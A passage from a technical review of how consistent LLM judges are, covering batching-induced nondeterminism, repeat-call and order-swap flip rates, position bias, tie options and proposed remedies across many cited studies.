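The float16 count is lower than 62, probably because the first run used a different GPU. Servers commonly use bfloat16, which has three fewer binary digits of precision than float16. As that difference predicts, the shifts were exactly eight times as large, so the 0.05 limit does not apply to bfloat16. When a fine-tuned version of the model answered school mathematics questions in bfloat16, the median gap at a flip was 0.125 and the widest was 0.5. One trained variant flipped at a gap of 0.875.

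Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also warn that a test can miss the effect. In bfloat16, with texts of 256 tokens, batching shifted the gap at about 54% of positions, whether the batch held 8, 16 or 32 texts. With 512 tokens, it shifted nothing at any of these batch sizes. With 384 tokens, it shifted nothing in batches of 32 but more than half the positions in batches of 8 and 16. Apparently the kernels added numbers in the same order with and without batching for some input shapes. A developer whose test prompts all have an unaffected length could measure perfect determinism and then lose it with slightly shorter prompts. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty did not check whether the same lengths are unaffected on other hardware, and they consider a flip rate meaningless unless it is reported with the text length and batch size.

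The detailed measurements in this study come from half-billion-parameter models. Two 7-billion-parameter models were also checked and had flip rates of 1.04% and 0.42%, but they used compressed weights, which alter the arithmetic. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives better evidence for larger models. It compared batched output with a deterministic reference on mathematics and coding tasks, and found flips at 0.3–1.3% of steps in five models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Together with the Feynman test on a 235-billion-parameter model, this makes it unlikely that the effect is limited to small models.

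Chu and colleagues also checked whether rounding errors build up over a long answer, as Yuan and colleagues suggest. They tracked the intermediate results that a model stores for each token and compared them with the reference. The deviation stayed flat until the first changed token, then jumped at least twelvefold. Long answers seem to diverge more often because they contain more near-ties, not because rounding errors build up.

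### What this means for a judge

None of these experiments used a judge, so only rough inferences can be drawn from their numbers. Suppose a judge has to begin its output with "A" or "B", and for one pair "A" scores 12.50 and "B" 12.47 on a quiet server. On a busy server the scores are 12.48 and 12.49, and the verdict changes. The gap has shifted by 0.04, well within the range that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty observed in float16. At temperature 1 this judge would pick "A" about 51% of the time on the quiet server, so it had almost no preference. The gap of 0.5 in the earlier example, with scores of 2.0 and 1.5, would be too large to reverse in float16 and nearly always too large in bfloat16.

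An LLM judge that outputs its verdict before any reasoning should change that verdict between identical runs only on pairs where its logits for "A" and "B" are nearly equal. If the service returns log-probabilities for both tokens, a developer can find these pairs with one call each, because the difference between the log-probabilities equals the difference between the logits.

A judge that reasons before giving its verdict has many more chances to diverge between runs. Its explanation might begin "Answer X is more", with "detailed" and "verbose" almost tied for the next word. That word can determine whether the explanation praises or criticises X, and the verdict follows the explanation. When the judge reaches its verdict, the gap between "A" and "B" may be wide in both runs, so the verdict's log-probabilities would not reveal the instability.

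If each token has a 0.5% chance of flipping, the chance that a 300-token explanation changes somewhere is 1 − 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 78%. This treats the tokens as independent, which is only roughly true. Most of these changes probably affect the wording but not the verdict. The closest measurement is in *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which had two models solve 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the text changed on 790 problems but the final answer changed on only 33, or 2.5%. With Llama-3.1-70B, the text changed on 484 and the answer on 16.

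Close comparisons could well be less stable than this. Different ways of working a mathematics problem tend to reach the same right answer, but a judge choosing between two decent travel itineraries has no single right answer to reach. This is a guess about judges that Xin and colleagues did not test.

Models trained to reason at length seem the most vulnerable. Yuan and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in bfloat16 under 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, more than 90% of the answers diverged, often early on, but accuracy varied little, with a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point. On a competition set of only 30 problems, the standard deviation was 9 points, which is equivalent to fewer than three problems.

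Caching and software changes can also alter the text. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested prefix caching, where a server stores its intermediate results for the start of a prompt and reuses them for other prompts with the same start. The model still generates a new response each time, unlike with response caching, which can spoil a repeat test. Switching prefix caching on changed the text of 34–47% of answers in three model setups. Average accuracy moved by less than one point, but 1–2% of answers went from right to wrong. Judge prompts usually open with the same long instructions, so the first call of a labelling job may compute them afresh and later calls may reuse the stored results. Verma also found that switching attention programs changed 39–55% of texts, while repeats with the same program differed on fewer than 1%. A software update halfway through a labelling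 job could therefore change some verdicts.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty got exactly the same statistics from batches of 16, 32 and 64, which suggests that the kernels switch between a few fixed orders of addition. If a repeat test sends ten identical calls in one burst, they may all run under similar conditions and agree, even if a call an hour later would not. The formulas for repeat disagreement assume independent calls, so spreading the calls over time is safer.

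### Remedies and who can use them

The most direct remedy is to use batch-invariant kernels throughout. The resulting slowdown varies a great deal. For one step of text generation on a batch of 32 requests, Zhao and colleagues measured 19.4 milliseconds with standard kernels and 88.4 with batch-invariant ones. Their system, CoRun, keeps most of the fast kernels and holds the batch size constant instead. It processes each prompt alone, then pads the batch with dummy entries during generation. With CoRun, the same step took 32.6 milliseconds.

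Xin and colleagues get closer to normal speed with Detent, a system that fixes the choice of kernel and its settings in advance. They noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that results vary because the serving software picks a kernel and its settings according to the batch. Detent took 1.04–1.17 times the standard time per token, compared with 1.67–10.3 times for the deterministic modes built into vLLM and SGLang, two common serving programs.

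Both systems guarantee identical output only within one fixed setup. CoRun's guarantee does not cover changes in hardware, kernel version, number format or the number of GPUs sharing the model. Detent's output can change when an operator retunes it for different traffic. Verma recommends that developers who want an exact replay record all of these details and more, including the state of the cache and the other requests in the batch, but does not promise that the replay will match.

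Higher precision makes flips rarer, although the order of addition can still vary. Full float32 roughly doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues propose LayerCast, which stores the model's weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 just before each calculation, using 34% less memory than full float32. On MATH500, 2.2% of answers still diverged with float32, and up to 3.4% with LayerCast.

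MarginGate, a system from Chu and colleagues, runs the model normally and checks the logit gap at each token. If the gap falls below a threshold, a slower deterministic calculation decides the token. This made every tested output of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B reproducible while rechecking 19% and 15% of steps, respectively. MarginGate had to recheck half the steps for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, so it may be less practical for reasoning models used as judges. The threshold comes from a calibration run, so MarginGate could still miss a flip at an unusually wide gap.

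Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty trained the model itself to widen its logit gaps. The share of answers that differed between solo and batched runs fell from 53.8% to 38.1%, but accuracy also fell, from 35.9% to 33.1%. The method looks unattractive for a judge because it would make verdicts on near-ties firmer without making them better justified.

All of these remedies require control over the model or its serving software, so they are available to developers who run an open-weight judge and to companies that host models, but not to customers who call a hosted judge. These customers often cannot even set the temperature to zero. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, requests to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 may still include a temperature, but it has no effect, so a developer could easily believe that the judge is running at zero. OpenAI's GPT-5 rejected the setting with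 an error message, which a user posted on the company's developer forum under the title *GPT-5 models*. In another thread there, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a user lists GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched off as an exception. Where the temperature is fixed at 1, ordinary sampling noise adds to the rounding effects, and the customer can only measure the total.

None of these remedies prevents the order of the answers from affecting a judge's verdict. With deterministic output, p and q, the probabilities that answer X wins when shown first and second, are each either 0 or 1, so one call per order shows whether the order changes the verdict. Near-ties remain, but the server now resolves each one the same way every time for a given order. Swapping the answers may reverse such a verdict, and some of what was variation between repeated calls would then appear as an order effect.

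## Experiments that repeat the identical question

The simplest test of a judge is to send it the same comparison many times and count how often the verdict changes. Researchers have done this with closely matched pairs they selected, with whole benchmarks, and with graders that see only one answer. The results range from no changes to about a quarter of repeated calls disagreeing. They depend on the judge, the temperature, the choice of pairs, and whether the answers stayed in the same order.

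### Twenty-nine close pairs

Yagubyan's test set has 29 questions in ten categories, from writing and coding to ethics. Each question comes with one answer from GPT-4o-mini and one from the larger GPT-4o. The paired answers are deliberately close in quality. When the judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, scored each answer on its own, the two sets averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. The judges then compared each pair 50 times at temperature 1 and ten times at temperature zero. They were instructed to reply with a single label ("A", "B" or "tie") and no explanation.

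| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mean repeat flip rate, temperature 1 | 13.3% | 13.9% |
| Median repeat flip rate, temperature 1 | 4% | 6% |
| Pairs with a flip rate above 20% | 8 | 8 |
| Share of all flips that came from those pairs | 76% | 78% |
| Mean repeat flip rate, temperature zero | 2.8% | 7.9% |

The averages describe hardly any actual pair. For each judge, eight pairs produced about three quarters of the flips, while many others produced none. The item-by-item results list 11 pairs on which GPT-4o-mini never changed its verdict in 50 calls, and 14 for GPT-4.1-mini. (The paper's own summary puts these counts at 8 and 10.)

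Only two pairs had flip rates above 20% for both judges, which is about what chance would produce. This is evidence against the idea that flips come from equal answer quality alone, since both judges should then be unstable on the same pairs. On one mathematics question, GPT-4o-mini departed from its usual verdict on 46% of calls and GPT-4.1-mini never did. On one ethics question, the rates were 0% for GPT-4o-mini and 38% for GPT-4.1-mini. A developer who finds the unstable pairs with one judge can't assume that another judge will be unstable on the same ones.

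### Repeat noise or order effects?

Yagubyan shuffled the order of the answers between calls, so some of the flips may be order effects. How many depends on what "A" means in the results. The paper uses "A" for the answer shown first in its analysis of position bias, but for GPT-4o-mini's answer in its limitations section.

"A" probably means GPT-4o-mini's answer, not the first slot. If it meant the first slot, a judge that always preferred the same answer would switch between "A" and "B" as the order changed, and its flip rate would be near 50%. A flip rate of zero would mean that the judge picked the same slot all 50 times, whichever answer was in it. GPT-4.1-mini would have to do this with the first slot on 11 pairs and with the second slot on three others, which is hard to believe.

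On that reading, a flip rate of zero is good, because the same answer won in both orders. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, "A" won the majority on 21 of 29 questions, which Yagubyan reports as a bias towards the first position. But if "A" is GPT-4o-mini's answer and the order was random, the judge was favouring its own model's answers. Yagubyan mentions self-preference as a partial explanation, but the two biases could only be mixed together if GPT-4o-mini's answer always came first. In that case the order was never randomised, and all the flips are repeat noise.

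The paper doesn't say whether the temperature-zero run fixed the order of the answers. It describes the run as a repeat of the pairwise comparison and recommends random order at temperature zero, so shuffling seems more likely. If so, a judge that always picked the first slot on some pair would choose each answer in about half of the ten calls. Ten random orders often split unevenly, so the average flip rate on such a pair would be about 38%. GPT-4.1-mini flipped on seven of the 29 pairs. If order alone had decided all seven, the mean flip rate over the 29 pairs would be about 9%. The measured mean was 7.9%, so order effects could account for the entire result without any repeat noise.

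The output format also suggests that order caused the flips. When a judge outputs only a label, rounding can change that label only if the two options are nearly tied, and a judge that close to a tie flips on almost half of its calls at temperature 1. Even a 40% flip rate implies a logit gap of 0.4. GPT-4.1-mini reached 40% on only four pairs, yet seven pairs flipped at temperature zero.

An order effect would explain the difference. For example, a judge might pick X 90% of the time when X is first and 40% when X is second. Over shuffled calls at temperature 1, its flip rate would be 35%. At temperature zero, it would always pick whichever answer comes first. This explanation is not conclusive, because rounding shifts may be larger in a commercial service than in the open models on which researchers have measured them. Even so, the 7.9% is not a safe estimate of repeat noise.

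### How many votes recover the usual verdict

Yagubyan also used the 50 verdicts on each pair to estimate how many calls a majority vote needs. For each number K, the simulation drew K verdicts at random and compared their majority with the majority of all 50, repeating this 500 times. One call matched the 50-call majority 86.6% of the time, three calls about 90%, 11 calls 95% and 20 calls 97%. The one-call figure is just 100% minus the mean flip rate.

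The 95% is an average over pairs that needed very different numbers of votes. On the 14 pairs whose flip rate, averaged over the two judges, was below 10%, three votes were enough to reach 95%. The other 15 pairs took 15 votes to reach 90%, and 50 votes were too few for 95%. GPT-4o-mini had a flip rate of 44% on one writing question and one coding question. If calls are independent and only two verdicts occur, 11 votes on a pair with that flip rate recover the usual verdict only 66% of the time.

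Based on this curve, Yagubyan recommends at least ten trials per comparison at temperature zero, in random order. For published results, Yagubyan recommends 20 trials and at least two judges. For leaderboards and model releases, Yagubyan recommends 50 trials and marking pairs above a 20% flip rate as uncertain.

The evidence for these counts is weak. The curve comes from verdicts at temperature 1, where flips are much more common, so it can't show that a judge needs ten votes at temperature zero. If the remaining flips are order effects, more shuffled votes only bring the count closer to an even split, and the winner is whichever answer happened to appear in the favoured position more often. Calling a deterministic judge once in each order would reveal the order effect with two calls instead of ten.

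The curve also measures agreement with the judge's own majority verdict. Yagubyan describes a single-call benchmark of 100 questions as having 13.6 "incorrect outcomes", but the study has no human labels for these pairs, and the majority verdict could be wrong.

### Repeats with the order held fixed

Ayyagari measured repeat disagreement separately for each answer order, so a change between runs can't be an order effect. The second pilot used 80 prompts from Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 user requests. For each prompt, Ayyagari generated one answer with Gemini 2.5 Flash and one with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and stored both. Two judges then compared each pair ten times in each order at temperature zero, with a limit of 4,096 output tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro's repeat disagreement was 6.2% in one order and 7.6% in the other, and Claude Haiku 4.5's was just under 3% in both. The two pilots together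 cost about $33 and took less than three hours, so a small project could run a test of this size.

Ayyagari limited Gemini's reasoning to 128 tokens, the minimum the model accepts, to save money, and this may have affected its result. Ayyagari did not test whether more reasoning would make the verdicts more consistent or give repeated runs more places to diverge.

The main experiment covered full benchmarks. Ten candidate models each answered every prompt, and the judge compared each answer with a fixed reference answer, which always came first. This gave 5,000 comparisons on Arena-Hard and 8,050 on AlpacaEval 2, another set of user instructions. Each comparison was repeated ten times. The table gives the repeat disagreement. Its last column is based on separate scores for MT-Bench's opening questions and shows how often the higher-scoring of two models changed between runs.

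| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench, from scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9% | 5.3% | 5.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 9.7% | 12.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.6% | – | 14.7% |

On Arena-Hard, the least stable judge disagreed with itself about 40 times as often as the most stable one, although all four ran on the same cloud platform at the same temperature. Caching may explain some of that gap, since Ayyagari did not rule it out. Model size doesn't guarantee stability, since Haiku is Anthropic's small model.

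Flips were again concentrated in a minority of comparisons. Over ten runs, Gemini changed its verdict at least once on 12.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons. Only 26% of these unstable comparisons had a single dissenting run, and half split 7–3 or closer. These splits imply a repeat flip rate of roughly 3.4%, which is the figure to compare with Yagubyan's.

Averaging can remove most of the effect of inconsistency between repeated judgments on a leaderboard, but it doesn't help with a training set. With Gemini as the judge, the top five models were the same in all ten runs. Sonnet 4.5 was less consistent, and its top three differed in at least half of the pairs of runs.

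In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) ran a similar check on a wider range of judges. Eleven models compared 2,303 pairs of answers to safety-related prompts at temperature zero, giving only a verdict. Mixtral 8x7B repeated every verdict, and seven other judges changed between 0.1% and 1.6% of theirs. GPT-4o changed 3.1%, Llama 3 70B 4.2% and GPT-4 Turbo 5.7%. The win rates of the models being judged shifted by at most 0.6 points.

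Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant attribute changed votes to batching, and suggest that a changed vote may be harmless if it only reflects two answers that are about equally safe. This is reasonable for a win rate but less reassuring for preference labels. The judges could have declared a tie, and a label that says one answer is safer will train a model on a difference that the judge did not find when asked the same question again.

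### When the temperature isn't zero

Some judges run at a higher temperature than their users think. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, examined aisev, an open-source tool from Japan's AI Safety Institute that uses a language model to pass or fail answers in safety evaluations. The tool called its grader without setting a temperature, so the provider silently applied its default of 1.0. Over 20 identical runs, the grader's disagreement with itself reached about 50% on items near the pass mark.

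Setting the temperature to zero made flips rarer but did not stop them. Tamba made 690 calls to models from two providers under several settings. The strictest was top-k = 1, which allows the model to choose only its highest-scoring token. One or two of seven borderline items still changed between pass and fail. The grader sees only one answer at a time, so answer order cannot explain these flips. They are therefore cleaner evidence of repeat noise than Yagubyan's run at temperature zero, although seven items is a very small sample.

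A developer who forgets to set the temperature can fix that, but newer models increasingly lack the setting. Tamba reports that Anthropic had already removed it from Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 before Fable 5.1.

A repeat test at temperature zero on an older model is a poor guide to how consistent these judges are. In Yagubyan's experiment, GPT-4o-mini's flip rate was almost five times as high at temperature 1 as at zero. Newer models may well be more consistent than GPT-4o-mini when they sample, but a developer would have to measure this at the setting the provider imposes.

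### Yes-or-no labels and scores

Some preference labels are derived from judgments other than direct comparisons. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) tested three open models on several kinds of judgment. They ran each model three times on each item at temperature 0.6, so the results include ordinary sampling noise. They measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like Cohen's kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Alpha also handles more than two runs and can count a near miss on an ordered scale as a smaller disagreement.

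| Judge | Is the summary factually consistent? | Which conversation is better? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

All three judges were more consistent when they gave a yes-or-no label than when they compared two conversations. The yes-or-no task was also narrower, though, because the judges only had to check a short summary against an article, while each conversation they compared included a follow-up question. On the comparisons, Qwen3 gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time, so any two runs disagreed at least 26% of the time on average. When the judges rated summaries from 1 to 5, consistency depended on the criterion, with DeepSeek and Qwen3 fairly stable on coherence and very unstable on fluency.

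Haldar and Hockenmaier's results don't really support their conclusion that switching off sampling makes a judge less accurate. On the yes-or-no task, Qwen3's accuracy against human labels was 79.2% without sampling and averaged 79.4% for a single sampled run. Without sampling, DeepSeek lost 0.5 points and Llama lost 0.7. None of these differences exceeds the standard deviation between sampled runs. A majority vote of three sampled runs beat the run without sampling by 1.4 to 3 points, but this is a reason to make three calls and little evidence against temperature zero.

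A judge has more ways to contradict itself when it gives numerical scores. In *Same Input, Different Scores*, Lau (2026) had five commercial models score a company chatbot's answers between 0 and 1 for relevance, accuracy and completeness, ten times at temperature zero and ten times at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature from 1 to zero removed nearly all the variation in Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores and some of the variation in the two GPT-4o models' scores. It hardly reduced the variation in the two Claude models' scores, and Haiku 4.5's completeness scores varied more at zero than at 1.

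This same Haiku model almost never changed its verdict in Ayyagari's comparisons, so stability on one kind of judgment may not carry over to another. Lau's software also recorded wrong scores when the models ignored the required format, which may explain some of the variation Lau found.

An answer's score can vary between runs without changing which answer scores higher. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored 30 answers five times at each of three temperatures. The average standard deviation of an answer's scores was 0.07 at temperature zero, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. The correlation between the average scores and the answers' intended levels of sycophancy stayed at about 0.88 at all three temperatures.

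But a stable ranking was easy to get here because the answers came from three widely separated levels and each average combined five scores. Preference labels often depend on much smaller gaps and on one score per answer. If two answers' true scores are one point apart and each measured score has a standard deviation of 1, scoring each answer once puts the worse one ahead about 24% of the time, assuming normally distributed errors.

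Ayyagari's results suggest that scoring answers separately to avoid position bias doesn't necessarily reduce noise between repeated runs, even at temperature zero. The judges scored each answer alone from 1 to 10. With Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, the higher-scoring of two models changed between runs 14.7% of the time, compared with 3.6% disagreement in direct comparisons. The two tests used different questions and pairs, and a change from a lead to a tie counted as a full change, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

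Vague questions also made scores less stable. Ayyagari's judges received MT-Bench's follow-up questions without the conversation before them, so a request to revise "your previous answer" did not include that answer. Gemini's scores on these items varied about twice as much as on the opening questions.

### Why rates from close pairs do not carry over

A repeat test with a fixed order shows whether a judge is noisy and on which pairs. It can't prove that a pair is free of noise. If ten identical calls all return the same verdict, the 95% Wilson interval still allows up to a 28% chance that the next call will differ. The test also can't detect position bias, because the order never changes.

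The average flip rate also depends on which pairs are tested. More than half of Yagubyan's pairs were in the unstable group, which had a mean flip rate of 23.6%, and the rest averaged 2.9%. If only a tenth of a developer's pairs were like the unstable group, the same judges would have a flip rate of about 5% at temperature 1, compared with the 13.6% that Yagubyan reports. The rate could also be higher than in a benchmark, for example if the developer samples both answers from one model and they come out almost alike. Tamba's result of one or two flips among seven borderline items can't be converted into an overall rate without knowing how many items in the full evaluation are borderline.

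Two of the studies had GPT-4o-mini compare pairs of answers at temperature zero, which allows a rough check. Its flip rate was 2.8% on Yagubyan's close pairs, though order effects may have contributed. On Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's 2,303 pairs, which were not selected for closeness, 1.6% of its verdicts changed between runs, and its flip rate would have been even lower.

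## Experiments that swap the order of the answers

In recent experiments, swapping the order of the two answers made judges change which one they preferred in 10% to almost 80% of pairs. The rate depends as much on the task as on the judge, and partly on details of the prompt, such as whether it allows ties.

### Fifteen judges on two benchmarks

Shi and colleagues tested 12 commercial judges and three open ones. On MT-Bench, the judges compared the answers of 30 models with those of Vicuna-13B and had to pick a winner. On DevBench, a benchmark of software-development tasks, they compared the work of ten models with a human's and could declare a tie. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, giving 7,040 verdicts per judge and about 106,000 in total. The total in the paper's abstract is more than 150,000 evaluations, presumably because it includes the repeated calls and some comparisons of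 three answers at once.

On MT-Bench, the swap flip rate ranged from 18% for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 43% for Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.0 Pro. On DevBench, it ranged from 11% for Llama 3.3 70B to 77% for Claude 3 Haiku, excluding Gemini 1.5 Flash, which failed to give a usable verdict on 96% of calls. All 15 judges date from 2024 or earlier, so these rates are a poor guide to current models.

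Shi and colleagues conclude that the flips of capable judges are not random, because these judges were generally more than 85% stable under repetition. But a judge can meet that standard and still owe most of its flips to noise. With three calls per item and two possible verdicts, repeat disagreement is exactly twice the repeat flip rate. That makes it possible to convert the published MT-Bench stability figures and subtract them from the swap flip rates:

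| Judge | Repeat disagreement | Swap flip rate | Left for order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0% | 24% | 24 points |
| GPT-4 | 6% | 18% | 12 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 18% | 10 points |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 22% | 43% | 21 points |
| o1-mini | 20% | 24% | 4 points |

The conclusion clearly holds for GPT-4o, but about half of Claude 3 Haiku's flips and nearly all of o1-mini's could be noise. The subtraction is rough because the repeats covered only 96 pairs per judge, and it assumes the swap test also ran at temperature 1.

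The study's best-known finding is that judges flipped less often when the gap in quality between the two answers was wide. Shi and colleagues measured the gap by how far a model's win rate against the baseline was from 50%, counting each flipped pair as half a win. The lengths of the question, the answers and the whole prompt had almost no effect on how often judges flipped, though answer length helped slightly to predict which slot a judge favoured.

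Part of the relationship with quality follows from the win-rate formula. Suppose a model wins in both orders on 50 of 100 questions, loses in both on 10, and the judge flips on the other 40. Each flip counts as half a win, so the win rate is 50 + 20 = 70%, a gap of 20 points from 50%. Without ties, the gap is half the difference between consistent wins and consistent losses, so a gap of 40 points requires consistent verdicts on at least 80 questions. Even a judge that flipped for reasons unrelated to quality would therefore seem to flip most when the gap was small. The explanation is still plausible, but a measure of quality that doesn't come from the judge, such as human ratings, would test it better.

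Four of the judges also had to pick the best of three answers, with each answer appearing once in each position. GPT-4o chose the same winner in all three orders 68% of the time, compared with 76% for pairs. GPT-3.5 Turbo's consistency fell from 70% to 34%. Some drop is inevitable, since a judge that picked positions at random would be consistent on half of all pairs but on only one in nine sets of three. Still, a developer who asks a judge for the best of several answers is likely to see more order effects than a test on pairs suggests.

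### Newer judges still flip

In 2026, three groups ran swap tests on newer judges and found high flip rates, partly because they chose difficult comparisons. Zarei and colleagues had four models summarise 200 science articles from the *Guardian* and compared every pair of summaries of the same article, which gave 1,200 pairs. At first, the longer summary won 74% of the decided pairs. The models then rewrote their summaries until each was about a tenth as long as its article, and the longer one won 57%. On these closely matched pairs, with no ties allowed, the swap flip rate ranged from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

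The verdicts that stayed the same after the swap almost always formed coherent rankings. Zarei and colleagues took sets of three summaries where the judge had a consistent winner for every pair, and checked for cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Cycles appeared in at most 1.7% of these sets. For DeepSeek-V3.1, with the article placed first, only 117 of 800 sets qualified for the check.

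*LLMAdBench* tested eight judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on where to put an advertisement in a chatbot's answer. The two versions in a pair had the same answer and advertised the same product, but in different places. Each judge answered six questions about each of 3,096 pairs, half of which labelled the advertisement as sponsored. Averaged over judges and questions, 31.4% of verdicts failed the swap test, counting changes between a tie and a preference as failures. Grok 4.1 had the lowest rate, 24.4%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro the highest, 44.1%.

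On overall preference, the question closest to a preference label, the mean error was 25.3% with the sponsored label and 32.9% without it. The prompt told judges to declare a tie when they were uncertain, but none did so on more than 4.4% of pairs, so most of these errors were probably full reversals. The error rate also depends on what the developer asks. On labelled pairs, GPT-5.4 failed the swap test on 13.1% of overall preferences but on 51.6% of verdicts about which advertisement it would be more likely to click, although it answered both questions in the same reply.

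*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest rate. At temperature zero, GPT-4o-mini picked the same slot in both orders on 78.7% of 263 pairs of creative writing. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so on 62.0% and Kimi-K2.6 on only 10.6%. Noise between repeated runs can't explain the two high rates, because choosing at random would produce a rate of only 50%. At least two of three trained annotators had agreed on the better text in each pair, so the pairs were not toss-ups for people.

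The same researchers tested the judges on 90 pairs of medical research reviews, and self-contradiction rates ranged from 21% to 56%. GPT-5.2 had the highest rate, but with so few pairs its 95% interval runs from about 45% to 65%, so its verdicts may be no more consistent than coin tosses.

### The same judge on different tasks

DeepSeek-V4-Flash looks like a badly biased judge on creative writing, but it had almost no overall lean on summaries. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, used a statistical model to separate a judge's opinion of two answers from its position bias. The model gives each pair a preference θ, which is positive if X is better than Y, and gives each judge a bias β, which is positive if the judge favours the first slot. Leaving ties aside, the logarithm of the odds that X beats Y is

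2θ + 2β when X comes first, and 2θ − 2β when X comes second.

Subtracting the second expression from the first and dividing by four gives β. A developer who tests only one order can learn the sum θ + β but can't tell whether the judge favours an answer for its quality or its position. Zhang and colleagues had the judges' verdicts but not their odds, so they estimated β from many swapped pairs.

They applied this to three judges at temperature zero, using summaries from SummEval, a collection that people had already rated. The table shows the estimated bias and how often the first answer would win, ties aside, if neither answer were better:

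| Judge | Estimated β | First answer wins an even pair | First slot twice | Second slot twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.11 | 45% | 38 pairs | 68 pairs |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.57 | 24% | 27 pairs | 273 pairs |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −2.35 | under 1% | 1 pair | 794 pairs |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash reversed its verdict on 106 pairs, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as effectively position-invariant. Their description is true of its average lean. Their statistical model gives each judge a single β for all pairs, so flips in opposite directions largely cancel, as they do in the first-slot index.

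Claude Haiku 4.5's position bias on these summaries is extreme, but it was probably much weaker in Ayyagari's pilot on Arena-Hard. The overall winner in that pilot stayed the same when the order of the answers was swapped, and a bias as strong as the one on these summaries would probably have changed it.

The direction of a judge's position bias can change between tasks. In Shi and colleagues' study, GPT-4 very slightly favoured the second slot on MT-Bench and the first on DevBench. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had almost no preference on MT-Bench but favoured the second slot on DevBench. A bias measured on a public benchmark therefore can't be used to correct a judge's verdicts on other data.

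The early finding that judges favour the first answer also no longer holds as a general rule. On overall preference in *LLMAdBench*, six of the eight judges leaned towards the second version, Llama 4 Maverick leaned towards the first, and GPT-5.4 had no clear lean. Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the first version in only 35–37% of its untied verdicts. Human annotators, who saw the versions in random order, picked the first in 51% of theirs. On average they had hardly any lean, but this doesn't show that each person would have chosen the same version after a swap.

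### What happens when a judge may declare a tie

To test whether allowing ties would help, Zarei and colleagues repeated their comparisons with a tie option, so a judge that couldn't separate two answers no longer had to pick one. In the table, "article first" means the article came before the two summaries in the prompt, and "article last" means it came after them. The last two columns show how many pairs had the same winner in both orders and so could supply a consistent preference label.

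| Judge and layout | Reversals, no ties | Reversals, ties allowed | Tie in one order only | Same winner, no ties | Same winner, ties allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, article first | 28.0% | 24.0% | 13.7% | 72.0% | 57.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini, article last | 45.9% | 42.1% | 0.8% | 54.1% | 57.1% |
| GPT-5-mini, article first | 27.1% | 12.8% | 26.4% | 72.9% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, article last | 48.6% | 32.3% | 24.8% | 51.4% | 37.9% |
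| GPT-OSS-120b, article first | 25.2% | 14.3% | 24.2% | 74.8% | 53.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120b, article last | 23.7% | 18.1% | 13.3% | 76.3% | 65.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, article first | 53.2% | 69.8% | 0.1% | 46.8% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, article last | 32.7% | 30.8% | 0.0% | 67.3% | 69.2% |

Full reversals became rarer in seven of the eight settings. But judges often returned a tie in one order and a winner in the other. Total disagreement, which includes these cases, rose in six settings. The share of pairs with a consistent winner also fell in six settings, by up to 25 percentage points.

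Losing those labels may be worthwhile if the judge had no good reason to prefer either summary. Zarei and colleagues found some evidence for this by measuring how similar the summaries were in meaning, on a scale with a maximum of 1. Pairs that tied in both orders averaged 0.893, compared with 0.865 for pairs where the judge picked a winner both times. The difference is moderate, and summaries with similar meanings can still differ in quality, so this result doesn't show that the ties were correct.

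DeepSeek-V3.1 hardly ever used the tie option, yet with the article first, its reversals rose from 53.2% to 69.8% when the option was added to the prompt. The new wording apparently strengthened its existing lean toward the first slot, whose share of verdicts rose from 76% to 85%. With the article last, the same change reversed GPT-4o-mini's lean, raising the first slot's share from 37% to 60%. Noise can't explain this shift, because GPT-4o-mini changed fewer than 3% of its decided verdicts when the researchers repeated identical prompts in that layout. A developer who adds a tie option has to measure position bias again, even if the judge never declares a tie.

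A judge's settings also affect how often it declares a tie. On identical pairs, GPT-OSS-120b declared a tie in 12.7% of calls with low reasoning effort, 5.8% with medium and 2.3% with high, although the researchers ran the low and high settings only once each.

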